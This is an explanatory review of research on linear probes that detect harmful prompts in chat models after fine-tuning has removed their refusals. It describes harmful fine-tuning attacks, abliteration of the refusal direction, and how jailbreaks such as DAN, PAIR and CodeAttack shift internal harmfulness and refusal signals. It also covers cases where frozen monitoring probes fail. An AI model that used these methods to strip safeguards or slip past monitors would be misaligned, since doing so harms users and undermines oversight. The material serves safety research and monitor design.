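# Linear probes for harmfulness in language models whose refusals were fine-tuned away

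## How fine-tuning removes refusals and how a probe reads a model

A chat model is a large language model trained to hold a conversation and to refuse some requests, such as one for a working phishing email. Further training can remove these refusals. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, whereas most safety tests use only the model's output text. Researchers use probes to find out whether a model that no longer refuses still represents harmful requests differently from harmless ones.

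### Refusal training and its undoing

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of writing. Nothing in that objective teaches it to decline a request. According to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), developers typically then run supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, and afterwards optimise the model against human preferences so that answers people rate highly become more likely. If the examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and the raters prefer refusals too, the model learns to refuse such requests.

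Fine-tuning is the same kind of training on a smaller dataset. Anyone who holds the weights can run it, and so can the customers of companies that sell it as a service. The trainer looks for the change Δθ to the weights θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

−Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here uᵢ is a user's message, sᵢ is the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the message), aᵢ is the answer the trainer wants, and p is the probability the model assigns to that answer. The same arithmetic makes aᵢ more likely whether it is a refusal or instructions for making explosives. Harmful fine-tuning means running this procedure on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and the dose is the number of such examples.

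Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples can make a model's answers much more harmful. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples, with five passes over each set. The examples came from a dataset that Anthropic had collected by attacking its own models. They then gave each model 330 other harmful instructions and used GPT-4 to grade the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of answers graded 5 rose from 1.8% to 88.8% after training on ten examples and to 91.8% with a hundred. For Llama-2, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% and 80.0%. Training on ten examples cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five weight updates for Llama-2.

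Those models are old, but the attack still works on newer ones. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran it on six open checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights) from four model families. They used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with little compute by training small low-rank additions to the weight matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. The clean checkpoints, from before the attack, refused at least 91% of the harmful test prompts, while the compromised ones, fine-tuned on a hundred harmful examples, refused at most 6%.

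Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples in which the model takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out innocent instructions. Fine-tuning on these raised the rate of worst-grade answers to as high as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. One pass over Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, raised it from 5.5% to 31.8%. Later results for benign data vary widely. Guo and colleagues got unsafe answers to as many as 85.7% of harmful prompts after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, while *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls the damage from existing benign datasets comparatively modest in its setting. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports an effect between these two. Training on school mathematics problems weakened safety substantially in two models, though less than harmful data did.

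### What a refusal rate leaves open

Fine-tuning that makes a model answer every harmful request may erase the model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests. A request for a nerve agent would then produce much the same internal state as a request for a soup recipe. The distinction could also be intact but no longer affect the model's answers.

Guo and colleagues argue that a model can still distinguish harmful from harmless requests after fine-tuning removes its refusals. In their view, pretraining gives the model representations of harmful content, alignment training connects those representations to refusal, and fine-tuning damages that connection. They point out that a few safety examples restore refusals, and that starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase cuts the success of harmful requests by 50% without changing the weights. The phrase's effect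 is weaker evidence than it looks, since a model that has begun to apologise may well go on to refuse any request. The quick recovery from a few examples is more suggestive, but it still requires inferring the model's representations from its behaviour.

Telling the two accounts apart requires looking at the model's activations, because the refusal rate would be near zero under both. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the more general point in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, that two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways.

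If a model's activations still distinguish harmful from harmless requests after fine-tuning removes its refusals, the operator could use them to flag harmful requests even while the model answers them. Otherwise, the operator would need a separate text filter.

### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

Nearly all current chat models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens and turns each into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the case of Llama-3.1-8B. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in that model. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Both add their output to the vector that is already there. Barez and colleagues write the rule for layer ℓ, leaving out some normalisation steps, as

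h′_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Every layer adds to the running vector h, called the residual stream, so at any depth h equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier modules. Information that an early layer adds therefore stays available to later layers unless some module cancels it.

Reading the stream requires choosing a layer and a token. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's vector can contain information about the whole prompt. Chat models also wrap each message in a template, which puts the same few marker tokens after every request. If a marker's vector differs between a request for a bomb recipe and one for a soup recipe, the difference must have come through attention. The model also predicts the first word of its answer from the last position. For example, Duan (2026), in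 *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, reads the last token of the formatted prompt at six depths, from layer 4 to layer 24.

### The linear probe

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed the linear classifier probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) as a way to see what each layer of a neural network makes available. Researchers train a simple classifier on a layer's activations to predict some property of the input, and leave the network itself alone. For a harmfulness probe the property is whether a prompt is harmful, and the classifier is one line:

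score = w·h + b

The vector h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and token. The vector w has the same length and holds one weight per entry, and b is a constant. The probe computes a score by multiplying h and w entry by entry, summing the products and adding b. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a prompt's activation lies along it. By the usual convention, a score above zero means "harmful".

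Logistic regression is one way to find w and b. It converts each score to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts w and b to minimise −Σ[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 for harmful training prompts and 0 for harmless ones. Another way, which needs no optimisation, is to set w to the mean activation over the harmful prompts minus the mean over the harmless ones. If activations had only two entries, with a harmful mean of (3, 1) and a harmless mean of (1, 1), then w would be (2, 0), and setting b = −4 would put the zero point halfway between the means. A new prompt at (2.5, 4) would score 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 − 4 = 1, so the probe would classify it as harmful.

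The difference of means ignores how widely the prompts spread around each mean. Logistic regression can adjust w to reduce the effect of variation unrelated to harm, so it often separates the groups better, but it can also fit chance patterns in the training set. With 4,096 weights, it can perfectly separate a few hundred prompts under almost any labels, even random ones, so only its score on prompts outside the training set is informative.

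Even when a probe scores well on new prompts, its result is correlational. It shows that someone can extract the information from the model, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021) reviews this and other standing criticisms in *Probing Classifiers*. The direction a probe finds is also not unique. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that 100 labelled examples per class were enough to fit a working direction in 12 models. The direction from the last token was almost at right angles to the direction from each entry's maximum over all tokens, and removing the last-token direction left the other essentially intact.

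### Thresholds, false positives and AUROC

Take six prompts with invented scores.

| Prompt | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Write an email that impersonates a bank to steal passwords | harmful | 2.4 |
| Draft a letter to frighten a witness out of testifying | harmful | 1.1 |
| How do I kill a Python process? | harmless | 0.3 |
| How can I read my ex-partner's messages? | harmful | −0.2 |
| Summarise the causes of the First World War | harmless | −1.3 |
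| Suggest a recipe for lentil soup | harmless | −2.0 |

The probe labels a prompt harmful if the prompt's score is at or above the threshold. With a threshold of 0, the probe catches two of the three harmful prompts but also flags the Python question. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that it labels harmful, is one in three. Raising the threshold to 0.5 stops the probe from flagging the Python question. Lowering it to −0.5 lets the probe catch the third harmful prompt, but it still flags the Python question.

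AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect ranking. The prompts in the table form nine harmful-harmless pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of them. In the ninth, the prompt about the ex-partner's messages scores below the one about the Python process. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89.

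Subtracting 2.5 from every score leaves the order unchanged and the AUROC at 0.89, but the highest score is now −0.1, so at a threshold of 0 the probe flags nothing. Lee and colleagues stress that AUROC does not change when all the scores shift past a fixed threshold together. It can also hide poor performance at the low false-positive rates that a working monitor needs. Even at a rate of 1%, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would raise 10,000 false alarms daily.

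Real probes can do much worse than that on benign prompts that sound harmful, like the Python question. The harmfulness probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged 29% to 42% of such prompts in a separate prompt set. The paper also found that a threshold that worked on one dataset did not work on another.

### Frozen and refit probes

Suppose a researcher fits a probe (w₀, b₀) on a clean checkpoint, and someone then fine-tunes the refusals away, producing a compromised checkpoint. The same prompt now produces a different activation, h′. The researcher can apply the old probe unchanged, as a frozen probe, and compute w₀·h′ + b₀. They can also fit a new probe (w₁, b₁) on activations from the compromised checkpoint, called a refit probe, and compute w₁·h′ + b₁.

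The frozen probe tests whether the direction learned before fine-tuning still separates harmful from harmless prompts. If its AUROC doesn't drop, that is evidence that it does. The refit probe tests whether any linear direction separates them. If the frozen probe fails and the refit probe succeeds, the distinction is still linearly readable, but along a different direction. If both fail, the probes have found no linear readout at that layer and token, though one may exist elsewhere in the model.

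A frozen probe can lose accuracy after fine-tuning even when a refitted probe can still read much of the signal. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) studied a model during reinforcement learning on code. Their probe was unrelated to harm and read which of several tasks a prompt had assigned to a named entity. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered about half the loss, though they warn against reading the remainder as the exact amount of information destroyed. Duan studied routine model updates and four kinds of safety probe, and found that retraining the probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost performance, so in those cases fine-tuning had mostly moved the signal and left it readable.

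*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows that a frozen probe can fail completely while the two classes stay separable. During fine-tuning, the activations for harmful answers moved across the probe's fixed boundary until it flagged none of them. Probes that the researchers updated along the way had to rotate by up to about 90 degrees to keep separating the classes. This was a severe test, because the training used the probe itself to penalise the model.

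To test whether a model's representation of harmfulness survived fine-tuning, a frozen probe is stricter than a refitted one, because harmful prompts tend to contain different words from harmless ones and a new classifier can detect that difference in almost any model. The frozen probe is also the test that matters to an operator who has installed a monitor and does not know that the weights have changed.

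### Early evidence on harmfulness and refusal

The idea that a model might detect harm and comply anyway predates most of this work. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used 64 harmful and 64 benign instructions to extract a harmfulness direction from the chat model Vicuna-13B. It classified new instructions with over 90% accuracy. They then added jailbreaks, which are pieces of text designed to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. One worked about half the time and another in the vast majority of cases, yet accuracy stayed above 90% with either. Zou and colleagues concluded that the model had "a consistent internal concept of harmfulness" and complied for some other reason. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a classifier's accuracy, especially since the harmful and benign instructions came from different datasets and probably differed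 in style too. Jailbreaks also leave the model's weights unchanged, so the result does not automatically apply to fine-tuning, which changes them.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) changed the activations of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, rather than only reading them. At each layer and each template token after the instruction, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones. They kept the resulting vector that best controlled refusal, r. To remove it, they replaced every activation x with x − r̂(r̂·x), where r̂ is r scaled to length one, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Making the same change permanently in the weights is called abliteration. Adding r made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list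 the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that controls refusal need not be the model's only representation of it.

The refusal direction is computed by the same subtraction as a difference-of-means harmfulness probe. A clean chat model refuses nearly all harmful prompts, so a classifier that separates them from harmless prompts could be detecting either the harm or the coming refusal. Fine-tuning that removes refusals may affect these two signals differently, so *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) measures them separately. It tests for harmfulness in what each module adds to the residual stream and for evidence of refusal in the stream itself.

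## Where a model encodes harmfulness and where it encodes refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that chat models encode harmfulness and refusal at different tokens, a few positions apart. They also report that harmful fine-tuning makes a model comply with requests it used to refuse, but leaves its harmfulness signal almost unchanged. If they are right, the token a researcher probes largely determines which signal the probe measures.

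### Two tokens and four groups of prompts

Zhao and colleagues started from the observation that removing the marker tokens a chat template puts after a user's instruction made models refuse harmful instructions much less often. The wording of the request was the same either way, so at least part of the refusal seems to form while the model processes those tokens.

They therefore compared the residual stream at two tokens. The last instruction token is the final token of the user's message, such as the question mark in "How do I make a cake?" The last template token is the final marker before the answer begins.

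Models usually refuse harmful prompts and accept harmless ones, so the prompts that help distinguish harmfulness from refusal are those where the model errs. Zhao and colleagues collected harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless instructions that it refused, along with harmful ones it refused and harmless ones it accepted. None of the instructions used a jailbreak.

The refused harmful and accepted harmless prompts form two reference clusters. At a given layer and token, let μ_RH be the centre of the refused harmful cluster (its mean activation) and μ_AH the centre of the accepted harmless one. A prompt with activation h then gets the score

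s(h) = cos(h, μ_RH) − cos(h, μ_AH)

where cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|) is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Suppose activations had two entries, with μ_RH = (3, 1) and μ_AH = (1, 3). A prompt at (2, 1) has a cosine of 0.99 with the first centre and 0.71 with the second, so it scores 0.28 and falls on the refused harmful side.

When h and both centres are scaled to length one, the score is the dot product of h with the difference between the centres. It is therefore a linear difference-of-means probe on length-normalised activations, with its threshold fixed at zero.

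At the last instruction token, accepted harmful prompts tended to fall on the same side as refused harmful ones, and refused harmless prompts on the same side as accepted harmless ones, so a prompt's position depended little on the model's response. At the last template token, both groups switched sides and fell with prompts that had received the same response. Zhao and colleagues also checked the other template markers and some tokens just before them. Averaged over the middle layers, the last instruction token was the only position where both groups fell on the side matching their harmfulness in every model they tested.

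They raise an objection to their own reading, which is that the last template token might also encode harmfulness, but incorrectly. Perhaps the model accepted a harmful prompt because it had misjudged the prompt by that token. The position of an activation isn't enough to tell whether this is true, so they changed the activations and observed what the model did.

### Reply inversion

Subtracting one cluster centre from the other at the last instruction token gives a harmfulness direction, and doing the same at the last template token gives the refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1 in Llama 2, according to Zhao and colleagues. Adding either direction to the activations of a harmless instruction makes the model refuse it. We therefore can't tell the directions apart by refusal alone, because the model might refuse after being pushed towards representing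 the instruction as harmful or after being pushed directly towards refusing.

In the reply-inversion test, steering a model toward harmfulness and steering it toward refusal lead to different answers. Zhao and colleagues wrapped each instruction in a question, "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request therefore calls for the word that normally signals agreement, and a harmless one for the word that normally signals refusal.

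| Request in the question | Change to the activations | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | none | No |
| Make a cake | add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | add the refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | none | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | add the refusal direction | No |

The harmfulness direction changes the answer to match a different judgment of the request. It can't simply favour agreeable words, because it produces a refusal on the plain cake instruction. The refusal direction leads to "No" in both cases, including the bomb question, where "No" wrongly implies that the request is safe. This is what one would expect if the refusal direction favours refusal-like words whatever the question.

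The result is less clear for the refusal direction than for harmfulness. In the comments on Zhao and colleagues' forum post, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. They replied that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it may work shallowly by eliciting refusal words. They added that without the forced choice, the model might ignore the question and decline. So the test is evidence that the two directions have different effects, but it doesn't establish that either one represents a concept as people understand it.

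*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) repeated the steering with a harm direction and flipped a minority of replies, 33% in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### The fine-tuning attack

Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. They report in the abstract that this had "minimal impact on the model's internal belief of harmfulness", and on the project page they describe the signal as "largely unchanged". "Belief" is their term for the cluster an activation falls into. A harmful request that the fine-tuned model answers would therefore still lie near the harmful cluster, like the harmful prompts that the original model accepts. This fits Guo and colleagues' account, in which fine-tuning damages the connection between a model's representation of harm and its refusal.

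On the project page, Zhao and colleagues report that the model's beliefs about refusal also changed little. This doesn't fit so well with the idea that the last template token reflects whether the model will refuse, because its activations should then have changed a good deal when fine-tuning reversed the refusals.

The strength of the harmfulness result depends on where the clusters come from. A compromised model refuses almost nothing, so the cluster of refused harmful prompts can't be built from its own refusals. A researcher could keep the clean checkpoint's cluster centres and score the compromised checkpoint's activations against them, which would be a frozen probe. Or they could run the prompts that the clean checkpoint refused through the compromised one and compute new centres, which would be a refit probe and so a weaker test.

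In either case the score measures relative position. Suppose a harmful prompt has cosines of 0.70 with the harmful centre and 0.50 with the harmless one before the attack, and 0.40 and 0.35 after it. The prompt has moved away from both clusters and its margin has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.05, but it is still on the harmful side. Every prompt lands on one side or the other, even nonsense and harmless questions with alarming words. Nobody chose the zero point to give an acceptable false-positive rate, and a score of 0.2 doesn't correspond to any particular probability of harm. So a detector may work badly at its old threshold even though harmful prompts still lie nearer to the harmful cluster. Tests of frozen probes after known amounts of harmful fine-tuning examine this directly.

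### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, on the harmfulness signal. It classifies an instruction by the cluster its activation falls into, regardless of how the model answers. If the instruction looks unsafe, the operator can cut off the response. The detector needs no second language model because it reuses activations the model already computes.

The researchers compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model fine-tuned to flag unsafe content. The test prompts had jailbroken the target models by three methods: adversarial suffixes (strings of text optimised to break a refusal), persuasion, and ready-made prompt templates. The researchers also tested harmless instructions that the models had refused and harmful ones they had accepted. Latent Guard performed as well as Llama Guard or better across the jailbreaks. The widest gap they highlight is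 on persuasion prompts with Qwen2, where Latent Guard classified 75% correctly and Llama Guard 17.8%.

Latent Guard caught 75% of the persuasion prompts, all of which are harmful, but any detector can catch more harmful prompts by flagging more of everything. Zhao and colleagues also found Latent Guard especially good at recognising harmless instructions that the model had refused, which is evidence against that explanation. This result still doesn't give a false-positive rate for ordinary traffic, and Latent Guard missed a quarter of the persuasion prompts.

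"LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately" argues that Latent Guard is robust to fine-tuning attacks because the harmfulness signal it uses hardly changes. Its fixed threshold could still fail, however.

### The two directions in other model families

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the clearest attempt at replication in *HARC*. They extracted both directions from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-3-14B and Gemma-2-9B. For the two main models, Llama and Qwen, they used 300 harmful instructions from the AdvBench dataset and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of chat conversations. At each layer, they computed the difference of means at both tokens and measured the cosine between the two results.

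In Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions are closest around layer 12 of 32 and furthest apart between layers 20 and 28. In Qwen, the cosine similarity between them stays between 0.05 and 0.17 across most of the network, rising only modestly at layers 13 to 19 and more sharply at layer 28, the last. A probe in the middle of Llama would therefore have trouble separating harmfulness from refusal, while one at the same relative depth in Qwen might not.

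The separation between harmfulness and refusal at the prompt varies across the five model families. Chua and colleagues found it cleanest in Llama and Gemma. They found more entanglement in Mistral and Qwen, although this seems inconsistent with Qwen's low cosines. They also chose each model's layer with a formula that rewards separation, so they compared the layers most favourable to the claim that harmfulness and refusal are encoded separately.

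Each of these cosines compares two directions that come from the same prompts with the same labels and differ only in the token used. A low cosine shows that the model separates the two groups of prompts differently at the two tokens, but not that one direction encodes harmfulness and the other refusal. The argument for that still rests on Zhao and colleagues' mismatched prompts and on reply inversion.

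Chua and colleagues' measurements on the model's answers are better designed for this purpose. They averaged the residual stream over the first 32 tokens of each answer. They got the harmful answers by removing the refusal direction during generation. For refusal, they subtracted the mean over harmful answers from the mean over refusals. For harmfulness, they subtracted the mean over benign answers from the mean over harmful ones, so both sets of answers complied with the request. In Llama, the cosine between the resulting directions fell from 0.45 at layer 12 to 0.27 at layer 27. In Qwen it rose from 0.42 to 0.69, so the two directions are much more closely aligned in Qwen's late layers.

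They then looked at prompts that had successfully jailbroken Llama, at layer 27:

- DAN, which asks the model to play an unrestricted persona, left the harmfulness signal strong and suppressed refusal. This is the pattern that Zhao and colleagues describe for some jailbreaks.
- PAIR, which uses another language model to reword the request, pushed harmfulness below zero while the refusal signal stayed active.
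- CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, suppressed both.

A harmfulness probe at the last instruction token would probably miss many PAIR and CodeAttack prompts, even on a model whose refusals had not been fine-tuned away. The PAIR result also fits poorly with the theory's account of refusal, since the model complied even though the refusal direction was active.

Results from other models are also mixed. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that in GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine of 0.16, and harmful and harmless prompts are about five standard deviations apart along the harmfulness direction. But refusal appeared to depend specifically on harm in only two of the paper's four models. In a third, it tracked moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was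 ambiguous.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. The change in the residual stream that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with cosines of at most 0.10. The effect of adding the harm direction at layer 10 faded before the output. Zhao and colleagues, however, made their models refuse with the same kind of addition, so the path from harm to refusal may differ between architectures.

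Refusal may not be a single signal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts prompts into the same four groups as Zhao and colleagues, then subtracts the mean activation for accepted benign prompts from the means for refused harmful and refused benign prompts. The cosine between the two resulting directions is only about 0.10, whereas it would be close to 1 if one direction carried every refusal. Much of the usual refusal direction therefore probably encodes harmfulness, or whatever else distinguishes harmful prompts.

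### Training the two signals to act together

HARC stands for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, the training method that Chua and colleagues built on these measurements. If some jailbreaks work by suppressing refusal while the harmfulness signal stays active, training the model to activate both together should make such attacks harder. Let p_harm be the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine between the activation at the last template token and the refusal direction. On a harmful prompt, the method adds a penalty of

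max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

with m = 0.5, so the penalty vanishes once both cosines reach 0.5. On a harmless prompt it penalises any positive value of either. A similar pair of penalties applies to the answer tokens, and two further terms train the model to refuse harmful prompts and keep its behaviour on benign ones close to the original.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the training reduced the average harmfulness of answers under four jailbreak attacks from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen. It did not make the models refuse more of the harmless prompts in one standard test. CodeAttack remained the most successful of the four attacks, as expected if the model shows little sign of harm under this attack for the method to amplify.

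Harmful fine-tuning undid HARC's protection in Llama after roughly 160 examples, about as quickly as it undid ordinary refusal training. Circuit Breakers, a defence that redirects activations on harmful inputs more broadly, remained partly effective until about 400 examples. Chua and colleagues suggest that HARC is easy to reverse because it changes only a small part of the activation space. They tracked attack success during this test, so it is unclear whether the harmfulness direction survived and only its link to refusal broke.

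### How the last instruction token can mislead

The last instruction token differs from prompt to prompt, a weakness that the last template token avoids. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can matter. They gave the same safety training to billion-parameter models from 75 pretraining runs and, following Zhao and colleagues, extracted a harm direction from each model at the last instruction token.

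In 71 of the 75 runs, the identity of the final token explained 97% to 99% of the variance in the harm scores. This is probably because 84% of the harmful instructions used to find the direction ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. In these models, the "harm direction" mostly detected how a sentence ends. In the other four runs, the final token explained only 3% to 5% of the variance, and Chang and colleagues don't know what the direction detects in those runs.

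The same imbalance in another study's prompts could reproduce the pattern Zhao and colleagues found at this token. If harmful instructions tend to end in a word and harmless ones in punctuation, accepted harmful prompts will be represented near refused harmful ones for that reason alone. The concern also applies to HARC, because its harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections. Reply inversion is harder to explain this way, because a direction that encoded only a missing question mark should not change a model's answer about whether baking a cake could cause harm.

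Some of the signal also remains after a correction for the final token. Chang and colleagues subtracted the average score for each final token, so that each prompt was compared only with others that ended in the same token. Harm scores from different pretraining runs on the same data still correlated at 0.74 in most of the data mixtures. The scores therefore reflect some consistent difference between prompts besides the final token, but the correlation doesn't establish whether that difference is recognised harm.

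They have stronger evidence that refusal is encoded at the last template token. They compared pairs of models whose pretraining differed only in the random seed, and tested whether the model with the higher refusal-direction score on a given jailbreak prompt also refused it more often. At the last template token in layer 13, the correlation was 0.575. At template tokens further from the end, it was at most 0.23 in the billion-parameter models, and for the harm direction it never exceeded 0.14. In one model, changing the activations to raise the refusal score from two standard deviations below normal to two above cut the non-refusal rate from 0.741 to 0.214.

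A harmfulness probe can be trained on activations at the last template token or the last instruction token. Every prompt ends identically at the last template token, but the harm signal there is mixed with refusal, which harmful fine-tuning changes. Refusal affects the probe less at the last instruction token, but the probe then needs harmful and harmless training prompts that end in the same way.

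## Testing a probe trained before the attack on the model after it

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee and colleagues ran the most direct test of harmfulness probes after harmful fine-tuning, applying frozen probes to six compromised checkpoints. The probes still ranked most harmful prompts above most harmless ones. How well they ranked them depended on the checkpoint, the layer, and whether the probe had been trained on the test prompts.

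### The attack

The training pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of prompts and answers with safety labels. Lee and colleagues trained on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They ran each attack three times with different random seeds, which changed the choice of training examples, their order and the starting values of the LoRA matrices.

They applied LoRA to the four attention matrices in every layer, replacing each matrix W with

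W′ = W + 2BA

Training adjusts only B and A. B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so the change they make to W has rank at most 16. In Llama-3.1-8B, the B and A matrices together contain about 13.6 million trainable numbers, less than 0.2% of the model's weights. The MLPs keep their original weights, although their inputs change. With three passes over the data in batches of four, 100 examples give 75 updates and five examples give about six.

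The training loss covers only the answer tokens. It neither directly rewards the model for erasing its internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests nor preserves that distinction, so the weight changes could damage it as a side effect.

To measure refusals, Lee and colleagues gave the models 100 prompts from AdvBench. An answer counted as a refusal if its first 400 characters contained a standard phrase such as "I cannot" and the text was reasonably predictable under the original model, a condition that excludes most gibberish. An attack counted as successful if the compromised model refused at most 20% of the prompts.

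| Checkpoint | Refused before (%) | Refused after 100 examples (%) | Successful runs with 5 examples | Successful runs with 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92–96 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 99–100 | 1–6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 99–100 | 0–2 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 99–100 | 0–2 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97–99 | 0 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 93–94 | 0–1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

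Every attack with 25 or more examples succeeded. Smaller attacks gave mixed results, and the counts in the table are rough, since neither five nor ten examples worked on OLMo-2-13B in a separate set of runs. Neither number worked on Tulu, but five examples worked every time on Llama-3.1-8B, which descends from the same pretrained model, so the difference probably comes from their later training. Because of this shared ancestry, the six checkpoints represent only four lineages.

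The compromised models mostly gave harmful answers, rather than just dropping refusal phrases. After the models were fine-tuned on 100 examples, Llama Guard rated 83% to 99% of their answers unsafe. Of 1,800 answers from the six models, only 131 contained no refusal phrase and were still rated safe.

If a model still refuses after ten fine-tuning examples, a probe's success on it is no evidence that probes work on models that have lost their refusals. This problem doesn't arise where Lee and colleagues compared different numbers of fine-tuning examples, because they used Llama, and five examples were enough to cut its refusal rate to between 0% and 5%.

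### The probe

Each probe was a logistic regression on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. Lee and colleagues fitted one at each of four depths, 30%, 45%, 60% and 75% of the way through the layers. In a model with 32 layers, these are layers 9, 14, 19 and 24.

The experiment used 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts, all from PKU-SafeRLHF. A prompt counted as harmful if the dataset's answers to it included unsafe ones of at least moderate severity, and as benign if all its answers were safe. The labels depend partly on how some other model answered, so a borderline prompt could land in either group. Drawing both groups from one dataset is still a better test than taking harmful prompts from AdvBench and benign ones from Alpaca, because a classifier that sees only the words can separate those two almost perfectly.

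The choice of token also affects what the result can show. The last token is part of the chat template, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mostly reflect the model's upcoming response. Harmful fine-tuning removes the refusal, so if the probe had detected only the upcoming refusal, its AUROC should have fallen to about 0.5.

### Ranking after the attack

Lee and colleagues report their results by cell. A cell is the AUROC over the 400 prompts for one probe on one compromised model, with a single checkpoint, dose, seed and layer. The Llama test has 24 cells, from six compromised models with four layers each. Three of those models come from runs at a dose of 100, and the other three from single runs at doses of 5, 10 and 25. The comparison between checkpoints has 72 cells, from six checkpoints, three seeds and four layers, all at a dose of 100.

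The frozen probe's AUROC ranged from 0.892 to 0.997 over the 24 Llama cells, and from 0.750 to 0.995 over the 72 cells at a dose of 100. In the best cells, the attack barely changed the ranking. At an AUROC of 0.892, the probe ranks the harmful prompt below the harmless one in about one in nine pairs, and at 0.750 in one in four.

These results rule out the possibility that the probes had detected only the coming refusal. They also fit the puzzling report by Zhao and colleagues that a model's activations at the last template token changed little after fine-tuning reversed its refusals. Two different methods therefore suggest that activations at this position keep much of their structure after such fine-tuning.

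On Llama, the probe's AUROC stayed at or above 0.892 at every dose tested, across a twentyfold increase in the number of harmful examples. The refusal rate was close to zero throughout, so these results compare different amounts of training after the model had begun to comply. Each of the three smaller doses was run only once.

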